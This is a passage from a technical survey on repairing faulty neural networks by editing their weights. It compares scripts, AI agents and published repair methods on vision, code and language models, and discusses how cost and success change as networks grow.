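Simple rules can still work well without a backup. Li and colleagues overwrote eight rows of a weight matrix in vision models with noise, the same kind of fault that Fan and colleagues had planted in a language model. A script that set rows of unusual size to zero recovered between 94% and 100% of the lost performance, so the agent had almost nothing to add. Nobody has reported the same comparison on Fan and colleagues' language model.

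### Understanding or search

An agent may repair a network because it understands what went wrong, or because it tries enough edits to find one that raises the score. In the vision study, the agent typically used only 4 to 11 of its 50 requests, and its successful repairs nearly always followed a correct diagnosis, which is hard to explain by blind search. But an agent can identify a flipped kernel without understanding how the whole network recognises a dog.

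Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested how much Claude Opus 5.5 could learn about small image classifiers from their weights alone, given as text without code, test runs or class names. The model was good at local calculations. For example, it correctly estimated that one network had stopped training after about three updates. That network's stored variances start at 1 and keep 90% of their old value at each update, so a nearly inactive channel's variance is about 0.9³ = 0.73 after three updates.

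The model was much worse at identifying what the outputs meant. In CIFAR-10's usual order, the vehicle classes are outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed moved them to 2, 4, 5 and 7, which did not affect the network's accuracy. The model correctly grouped these four outputs together but labeled them as animals, following the usual order. It also described a satellite-image classifier with 99.6% accuracy as a classifier of animal photos, and labeled its tree output "frog".

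The model seems to have combined real patterns in the weights with memories of famous datasets. Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and perhaps no reader could follow 125,000 weights without a calculator. The experiment also didn't involve editing, but it shows that an agent's explanation of a network can sound convincing and be wrong, so a successful edit does not prove that the accompanying explanation is right.

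GPT-6 Astra could use code and up to 50 test runs in WEBench, a benchmark of 1,461 problems on small networks. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) reports that Astra solved 83% of all problems but only 84 of the 138 repairs. It made all 59 repairs for which the weights alone determine the answer, but only 25 of the 79 that depended on how the network handled real data Astra could not see.

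Many of the failed repairs involved a classifier that had been further trained on mislabelled photographs. In the hardest group, Astra failed on 31 of 43 networks. In all 43 cases, it chose the size of the correction by judgment and never ran the repaired network, although the rules allowed test runs. Across all problems that depended on unseen data, Astra failed 41% of the time when it made no test runs and 20% when it made at least one. The problems differed, so this does not prove that testing helped.

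Astra made another mistake, based on a plausible assumption, when it had to merge pairs of similar dog breeds into single classes by rewriting a classifier's last layer. It generally averaged the two breeds' weights, which can make the merged class score too low. Suppose a photograph has the features (2, 1). Breed A, with weights (3, 0), scores 6, and breed B, with weights (0, 2), scores 2. The averaged weights (1.5, 1) score only 4, so an unrelated class scoring 5 wins. Taking the larger weight in each position gives (3, 2), which scores 8. Because the features are never negative, this score can't be lower than either breed's own.

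All ten of Astra's attempts failed, while the rule of taking the larger weight worked on eight of the ten networks. When Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani told Astra that the features are never negative, it found the rule on its own and solved eight networks. Short programs also solved many problems in several other groups where Astra had failed. Astra could write the necessary code but often chose the wrong method and did not check it.

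Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. On 30 problems chosen from those where the original Astra had done worst, it solved 13 and GPT-6.2 Astra solved 29. Choosing problems this way exaggerates the difference, but GPT-6.2 Astra was also the only one of eight models to repair the wrongly trained classifiers in this set.

### Choosing between a script and an agent

The sensible order is to start with whatever requires the least guesswork. Li and colleagues recommend the first four of these rules, and the fifth follows from the results of Bolla and colleagues:

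1. If an undamaged copy exists, compare the two models' weights and outputs. This directly locates most conversion errors.
2. If the kind of fault is known, use a script. It is about as accurate as an agent, runs in seconds to minutes and gives the same answer every time.
3. If the cause is unknown, use an agent, provided that the model has a reliable record of its normal activations and the fault has probably rearranged the weights without destroying information.
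4. Do not rely on an agent's verdict that a model is sound if there is no such record and the loss is small enough to be chance.
5. If the model learned the fault in training and labelled examples are available, try training first.

An agent's diagnosis can also improve the script. Once the agent has identified a new kind of fault, an engineer can add a test for it so that the script can handle the next case.

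## How cost and success change as networks grow

Researchers tested many of the methods described so far on networks with thousands or a few million weights. A larger network has more places where a fault could be, and testing each suspected neuron takes longer.

### Counting the runs

Llama-3.1-8B, a medium-sized language model, has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Ablating each neuron separately on 100 prompts takes about 46 million forward passes. If a computer can process 100 short prompts a second, this takes a little over five days. Testing all of the roughly 105 billion pairs of neurons at the same speed would take more than 3,000 years.

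Attribution patching estimates every neuron's effect from a gradient. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many neurons the network has. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so 100 prompt pairs take about as much as 400 forward passes. Ablating the neurons one at a time takes more than 100,000 times as much compute.

The difference grows with the network. If a model doubles both its number of layers and their width, it has four times as many neurons and about eight times as many weights, so each run takes about eight times as much computation:

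| Search | Runs needed | Total cost after doubling depth and width |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | The same number | 8 times |
| Ablating each neuron | 4 times as many | 32 times |
| Ablating each pair | 16 times as many | 128 times |

Attribution only gives estimates, so researchers still have to check the top-ranked neurons by exact ablation. For 50 neurons and 100 prompts, this takes 5,000 forward passes. People may also want to read what these neurons respond to. The human expert in the study by Choi and colleagues took 3.6 minutes per neuron, so 50 neurons would take three hours at that speed. The reading time depends on the length of the list, not the size of the network, although a larger network may need a longer list.

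Some checks can be done without running the network. The comparison that exposed the corrupted matrix in Fan and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model only requires reading the weights to find the largest and the median in each matrix.

### Search by halving

If a single neuron causes the error, a researcher can find it by repeatedly halving the set of candidates. The researcher gives half of the neurons healthy values and runs the network. If the error disappears, the fault is in that half; otherwise it is in the other half. Since 2¹⁹ is 524,288, 19 tests are enough for the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

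The healthy values have to come from an earlier version of the network or from a run in which it succeeds. Switching neurons off instead (ablation) would not work, because a language model with half its neurons off could not write sensible text.

Halving fails when two faults mask each other. Suppose neurons 3 and 6 out of eight are faulty, and the error disappears only when both are restored. Restoring neurons 1 to 4 leaves the error in place, so the search wrongly rules them out. Restoring 5 and 6 and then 7 doesn't remove the error either, so the search ends at neuron 8, which was never faulty. Halving would fail in the same way on the paired bugs in *Bench the Weights*.

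A small change to the procedure solves this example. The researcher restores neurons 1 to k together and uses halving to find the smallest k that removes the error. This gives k = 6, so neuron 6 is faulty. The researcher then keeps neuron 6 restored and repeats the search, which gives k = 3, so neuron 3 is also faulty. In a large model, this method takes about 19 tests per fault, while testing pairs would take billions.

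But this version only works if restoring more neurons never brings the error back. This condition holds if the healthy values come from an undamaged copy of the same network, but then comparing the weights directly is usually easier. The condition may not hold if the values come from another prompt, because some neurons compensate for others or cancel their effects.

### Sixteen methods on five image classifiers

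The broadest test of repair methods, by You and colleagues, compared 16 of them on five image classifiers. Six retrain or fine-tune the whole network, two change chosen layers, and eight change selected neurons or weights. The last group includes Arachne, CARE, NeuRecover, I-REPAIR and INNER.

The networks ranged from LeNet5, which has eight layers and reads handwritten digits, to DenseNet121, which has 249 layers and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. You and colleagues kept the images used for repair separate from the test images and ran every method three times on each network.

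Not every method worked on every network. Three of the six whole-network methods and five of the eight neuron-level methods could handle all five, but neither layer-level method could. REASSURE needs at least three fully connected layers in a row, which most image classifiers lack. The other, 3M-DNN, ran out of memory on DenseNet121. These are the average results where the methods did work:

| What the method changes | Relative change in accuracy | Errors corrected | Negative flips |
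|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Chosen layers | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Selected neurons or weights | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

Whole-network methods corrected about twice as many errors as neuron-level methods, but their average accuracy gain is misleadingly high. In five of their 30 trials, the method reduced accuracy by more than 10%. You et al. marked these networks as corrupted and gave no scores for them, so the average appears to exclude them. The average also depends heavily on one result. HUDD, which retrains a network on images similar to its typical failures, improved accuracy on ResNet18 by about 5%. If the 25 remaining trials count equally, this result adds 0.2 points to the average, which is more than the entire gain.

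Repairs that corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy were rare in every group. Only 11 of the 63 combinations of method and network achieved this, and 10 of those 11 used whole-network methods.

### Does the repair rate fall with size?

You et al. conclude that the methods become less effective as networks become more complex. Their main example is Apricot, which trains 20 copies of a network on different parts of the data, then moves the original's weights towards those of the copies that correctly handle an input the original gets wrong. Apricot corrected over 70% of the errors in LeNet5 but only 2.62% in ResNet18, and it corrupted DenseNet121.

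Arachne's repair rate also fell, from 12.70% to 0.34%. The formula printed for this rate, as the first section noted, cannot be the one they used. If the rate is a share of the original errors instead of all test inputs, multiplying it by the error rate and subtracting the negative flips should give the change in accuracy:

| Network | Error rate before | Repair rate | Errors corrected (points) | Negative flips (points) | Calculated change | Reported change |
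|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 2.10% | 12.70% | 0.27 | 0.41 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| VGG16 | 13.78% | 5.42% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| ResNet18 | 34.46% | 4.29% | 1.48 | 1.63 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| DenseNet121 | 28.30% | 0.34% | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The calculated and reported changes agree to within 0.01 points on all four networks, so the rate is a share of the original errors.

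The decline in Arachne's correction rate is less clear than it looks. Given the sizes of the test sets, Arachne corrected about 13 images for LeNet5, 37 for VGG16, 148 for ResNet18 and 24 for DenseNet121. Over the first three networks, the rate fell because the number of errors grew faster than the number of corrections. Only for DenseNet121 did the number of corrections itself fall sharply, to 24 out of about 7,000 errors.

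Even that result may not be due to size. Each network has its own set of images, and DenseNet121 has to choose among 1,000 classes, while the other three networks in the table choose among ten. You et al. also rank the networks by complexity, mainly the number of layers. In its standard form, DenseNet121 has about 8 million weights, fewer than ResNet18's roughly 11 million. The study is therefore good evidence that current methods struggle with deep networks on hard tasks, but weak evidence about the effect of the number of weights. Testing several sizes of one design on the same images would separate the effect of size from that of the task.

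### Robustness, fairness and new errors

You et al. also evaluated side effects that accuracy does not measure. They assessed robustness by the success rate of adversarial attacks, and fairness by comparing how a network treats two groups of images, such as faces of people of different races.

No method did well on everything. Apricot cut the success rate of attacks on LeNet5 by about 70%, while INNER raised it to 99.7%. But INNER also improved fairness the most, reducing the gap between groups by 34% in the face classifier and 8% in ResNet18. 3M-DNN widened the gap in the face classifier by 44%. HUDD, which had some of the best accuracy results, consistently made networks easier to attack.

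Methods that changed a network more tended to correct more errors but also introduce more new ones. Editable Training, which retrains a network so that later edits are easier, corrected about 36% of the errors in ResNet18. It also introduced new errors on about 12% of all test images, so accuracy hardly changed. GenMuNN, which makes small random changes to suspicious weights, introduced almost no new errors but corrected none of the existing ones on four of the five networks.

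Keeping the original network and averaging its confidence in each label with the repaired network's can limit such damage. In the example that You and colleagues analysed, this and similar combinations reduced negative flips, unfairness and the success of attacks, while accuracy stayed fairly high. But every input has to go through both networks, which matters more when they are large.

### Time compared with retraining

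A repair that changes only a few weights might be expected to take less time than retraining. In the tests by You and colleagues, it often did not:

| Method | LeNet5 | VGG16 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUDD (whole network) | 1 minute | 6.8 hours | 12.1 hours |
| FSGMix (whole network) | 9 minutes | 13 minutes | 25.5 hours |
| INNER (neurons) | 35 seconds | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Arachne (weights) | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 7.7 hours |
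| CARE (neurons) | 4 minutes | 20 minutes | 65.1 hours |
| I-REPAIR (weights) | 17 minutes | 36 minutes | 144.5 hours |

FSGMix fine-tunes a network on altered copies of its training images. INNER was the fastest of these methods on DenseNet121, but CARE and I-REPAIR took much longer than either whole-network method. Finding which weights to repair can take more time than is saved by leaving the others unchanged.

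The comparison looks similar for language models. Li and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*, trained four models to write fewer toxic continuations. One method, IRepair, uses gradients to find the layers most responsible for the toxic text and trains only those. The others train all the weights, either on harmless text or on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). The table shows the toxicity of each model's answers to 50 provocative prompts, as rated by an automatic scorer:

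| Toxicity (%) | No repair | All weights, harmless text | All weights, preference pairs | Selected layers (IRepair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (0.8 billion weights) | 41.9 | 28.2 | 30.6 | 19.2 |
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) | 39.7 | 32.1 | 23.5 | 20.8 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion) | 44.8 | 12.8 | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| Pythia (2.8 billion) | 39.0 | 33.8 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

IRepair beat training on harmless text in three of the four models, and its success did not decline as models grew. In all four, it also did less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. But on the largest model, preference training gave the best result and did less of this damage than IRepair. Scores often vary by ten points or more between runs, so small differences mean little. IRepair was the slowest of the three methods on every model. On Pythia, it took 75 minutes, compared with 53 for training on harmless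 text and 41 for preference training.

Li and Wang mainly tested whether a repair needs all of its training examples, using several methods to choose half of them. On GPT-2 XL, training all the weights on harmless text left toxicity between 10.8% and 27.7%, depending on which half they used. On Pythia, a random half did better than any carefully selected half and slightly better than the full set. Li and Wang suggest that larger models depend less on careful selection, though they tested only one model of that size.

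Using fewer examples saves time only if choosing them is quick. One method took 3.7 hours to select examples for an IRepair run on GPT-2 Large, and the run itself took 41 minutes. Li and Wang's method, which groups similar examples and keeps those furthest from the centre of each group, selected examples in ten seconds.

### Corrections to code models of different sizes

Gu and colleagues tested ASTRA, their closed-form repair for outdated function calls, on models with one, eight and nine billion parameters. Unlike the image classifiers in You and colleagues' study, all three models had the same tasks. The comparison with low-rank training shows how a local repair measures up against a cheap form of retraining:

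| Programs that pass their tests (%) | MiniCPM5-1B | OpenCoder-8B | OxCoder-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no repair | 7.4 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Python, low-rank training | 7.7 | 23.5 | 45.2 |
| Python, ASTRA | 40.2 | 61.9 | 47.3 |
| Rust, no repair | 6.2 | 37.1 | 32.5 |
| Rust, low-rank training | 11.6 | 52.4 | 74.3 |
| Rust, ASTRA | 77.1 | 90.8 | 82.8 |

ASTRA did at least as well on the larger models as on the small one. But its lead over training almost disappeared on the largest model, where the two-point difference in Python is not statistically significant. The models differ in design and training data, and low-rank training ran for only ten steps, so these results do not show that training always catches up as models grow.

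A local repair can also come before training. When Bolla and colleagues damaged small models in three ways at once, repair alone restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Training the repaired models on 32 examples then raised average accuracy to 85.9% after 25 steps and 94.5% after 500, above the original 72%.

### Why a larger network might be harder to repair

One possible reason is that larger networks have more backups for each part, so ablating a faulty part has less effect and a search may miss it. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, using the name task in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The models were all trained on the same text in the same order.

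Gupta and colleagues ablated the attention heads that find the right name and pass it to the output. They compared the models at equal damage, where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits to the right name's lead:

loss at the output = contribution removed − compensation by the rest of the model

Larger models compensated for less of the damage. In the smallest model, the undamaged parts compensated by about 0.55 logits, so the lead grew slightly. In the largest, they compensated by only about 0.12 logits, and the lead fell by 0.38.

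Most of the difference came from heads that lower the score of a name the model is about to repeat. In the smallest model, these heads normally reduce the correct name's lead by 1.1 logits, but they reduce it less when the lead weakens. In the largest model, they normally reduce it by only 0.2 logits, so less of the lead can be recovered this way.

Larger models still have backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues stopped the most responsive ones in the 12-billion-parameter model from adjusting, the loss grew by 0.30 logits. There were 34 of these heads, compared with one in the one-billion-parameter model. Their many small adjustments may partly cancel out. At least on this task, ablation should be a more reliable test in a large model, but a complete account of the model's behaviour would have to include more parts.

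Each neuron might also serve more functions in larger models, which would make it harder to change one function without affecting others. The automatic neuron descriptions by Bills and colleagues became much less accurate as the described models grew. This would fit that explanation, but it could also mean that neurons in larger models respond to things that are harder to put into words.

ASTRA and two other methods that write directly into the weights did the most harm to unrelated code in the smallest model. If neurons shared more functions in larger networks, these side effects should instead grow with size. Gu and colleagues suggest that a small model is harmed more because it has less spare capacity. ASTRA also changed a larger share of the MLP neurons in the small model (0.76% to 0.95%) than in the larger ones (0.22% to 0.52%), because its budget depends on the length of the answer.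 The researchers had tuned the method on the larger models, which may also explain part of the difference in harm.

Results from RESCUE, a method that learns which weights to switch off, similarly show that size alone does not prevent a precise repair. Liu and colleagues used it on two models with eight billion parameters, targeting one recurring mistake at a time. Average performance on other tests changed by at most 0.75 points in Qwen and 1.25 in Llama.

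### Agents on small and large networks

Agents have improved quickly on *Bench the Weights*, but its networks have at most 230 million weights. *WeightBench* covers a wider range, from control programs with 2,000 parameters to language models with 7 billion. It has 42 tasks, which it scores by combining the benefit of an edit with its costs:

score = gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × edit cost) × (1 − 0.1 × test cost)

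The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieves, and the damage is the loss on other tests. The last two terms measure how much of its allowance for changing weights and running tests the agent has used. An edit that achieves 80% of the possible gain, causes a loss of 0.1 on other tests and uses up both allowances scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.52. The average scores for three of the agents were:

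| Task | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read weights without running the network | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repair a network | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Recognise an impossible repair | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Write a network from scratch | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Compress a network without data | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Agents did best at reading small networks and writing control programs. Repairing language models was much harder. Four of the 13 repair tasks involved models that get stuck in loops while reasoning, like the one GPT-6 Astra repaired. Claude Opus 5.5 scored above zero on three of these tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one. No other agent tested on them scored above zero. GPT-6.1 Sol did not attempt them, so its repair average covers only the other nine tasks and is not directly comparable with the other agents' averages.

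Size is not the only possible explanation for the difference. The small networks mostly came with different tasks from the language models, and for half of the tasks the benchmark's own solution used information or methods that the agent did not have. Runs flagged for a possible breach of the rules count as zero until someone reviews them, so the scores may be too low. The benchmark can generate one kind of task at several depths, from three hidden layers to 24, but the published runs use only the default difficulty. Running the deeper versions would show more directly how an agent's success changes with size.

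An agent that can't tell an impossible repair from a difficult one may spend its whole budget on an ability the network never had. The three Claude models did no better than guessing at making this distinction, and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse.

### The largest networks repaired so far

The table shows the largest network on which each family of methods has made a successful repair in the studies discussed here:

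| Family | Largest network | Result there |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and ablation by hand | LLaMA-2, 7 billion weights | Stopped the repeated-word failure in sample outputs |
| Scores from passed and failed tests, followed by a search | Vision Transformer, about 86 million | RepTran corrected 74.7% of targeted errors |
| Attribution, followed by a calculated edit | OxCoder-9B, 9 billion | ASTRA raised the Python pass rate from 20.3% to 47.3% |
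| Learned switches | Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, 8 billion | RESCUE corrected over half of the collected mathematics errors |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Gemma-2-2B, 2.6 billion | SHIFT made a profession classifier rely less on gender |
| Agents | Qwen3.5-27B, 27 billion | Raised a corrupted copy from 0% to 33.0% |

The agent's repair of a 27-billion-parameter model is a weaker result than those of RESCUE and ASTRA, because it removed a planted fault that stood out in the weights, while RESCUE and ASTRA corrected errors that the models had learned in training. Retraining has no comparable size limit, since developers routinely fine-tune models much larger than any in the table.

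The largest gap is in search-based repair, which has worked on a network of 86 million weights but has not been shown to work on a language model with billions. Ishimoto and colleagues, who developed RepTran, expect that it could in principle apply to language models, because these contain the same kind of MLP blocks. They leave open whether changing only those blocks would be enough and whether the search would finish in a practical time.
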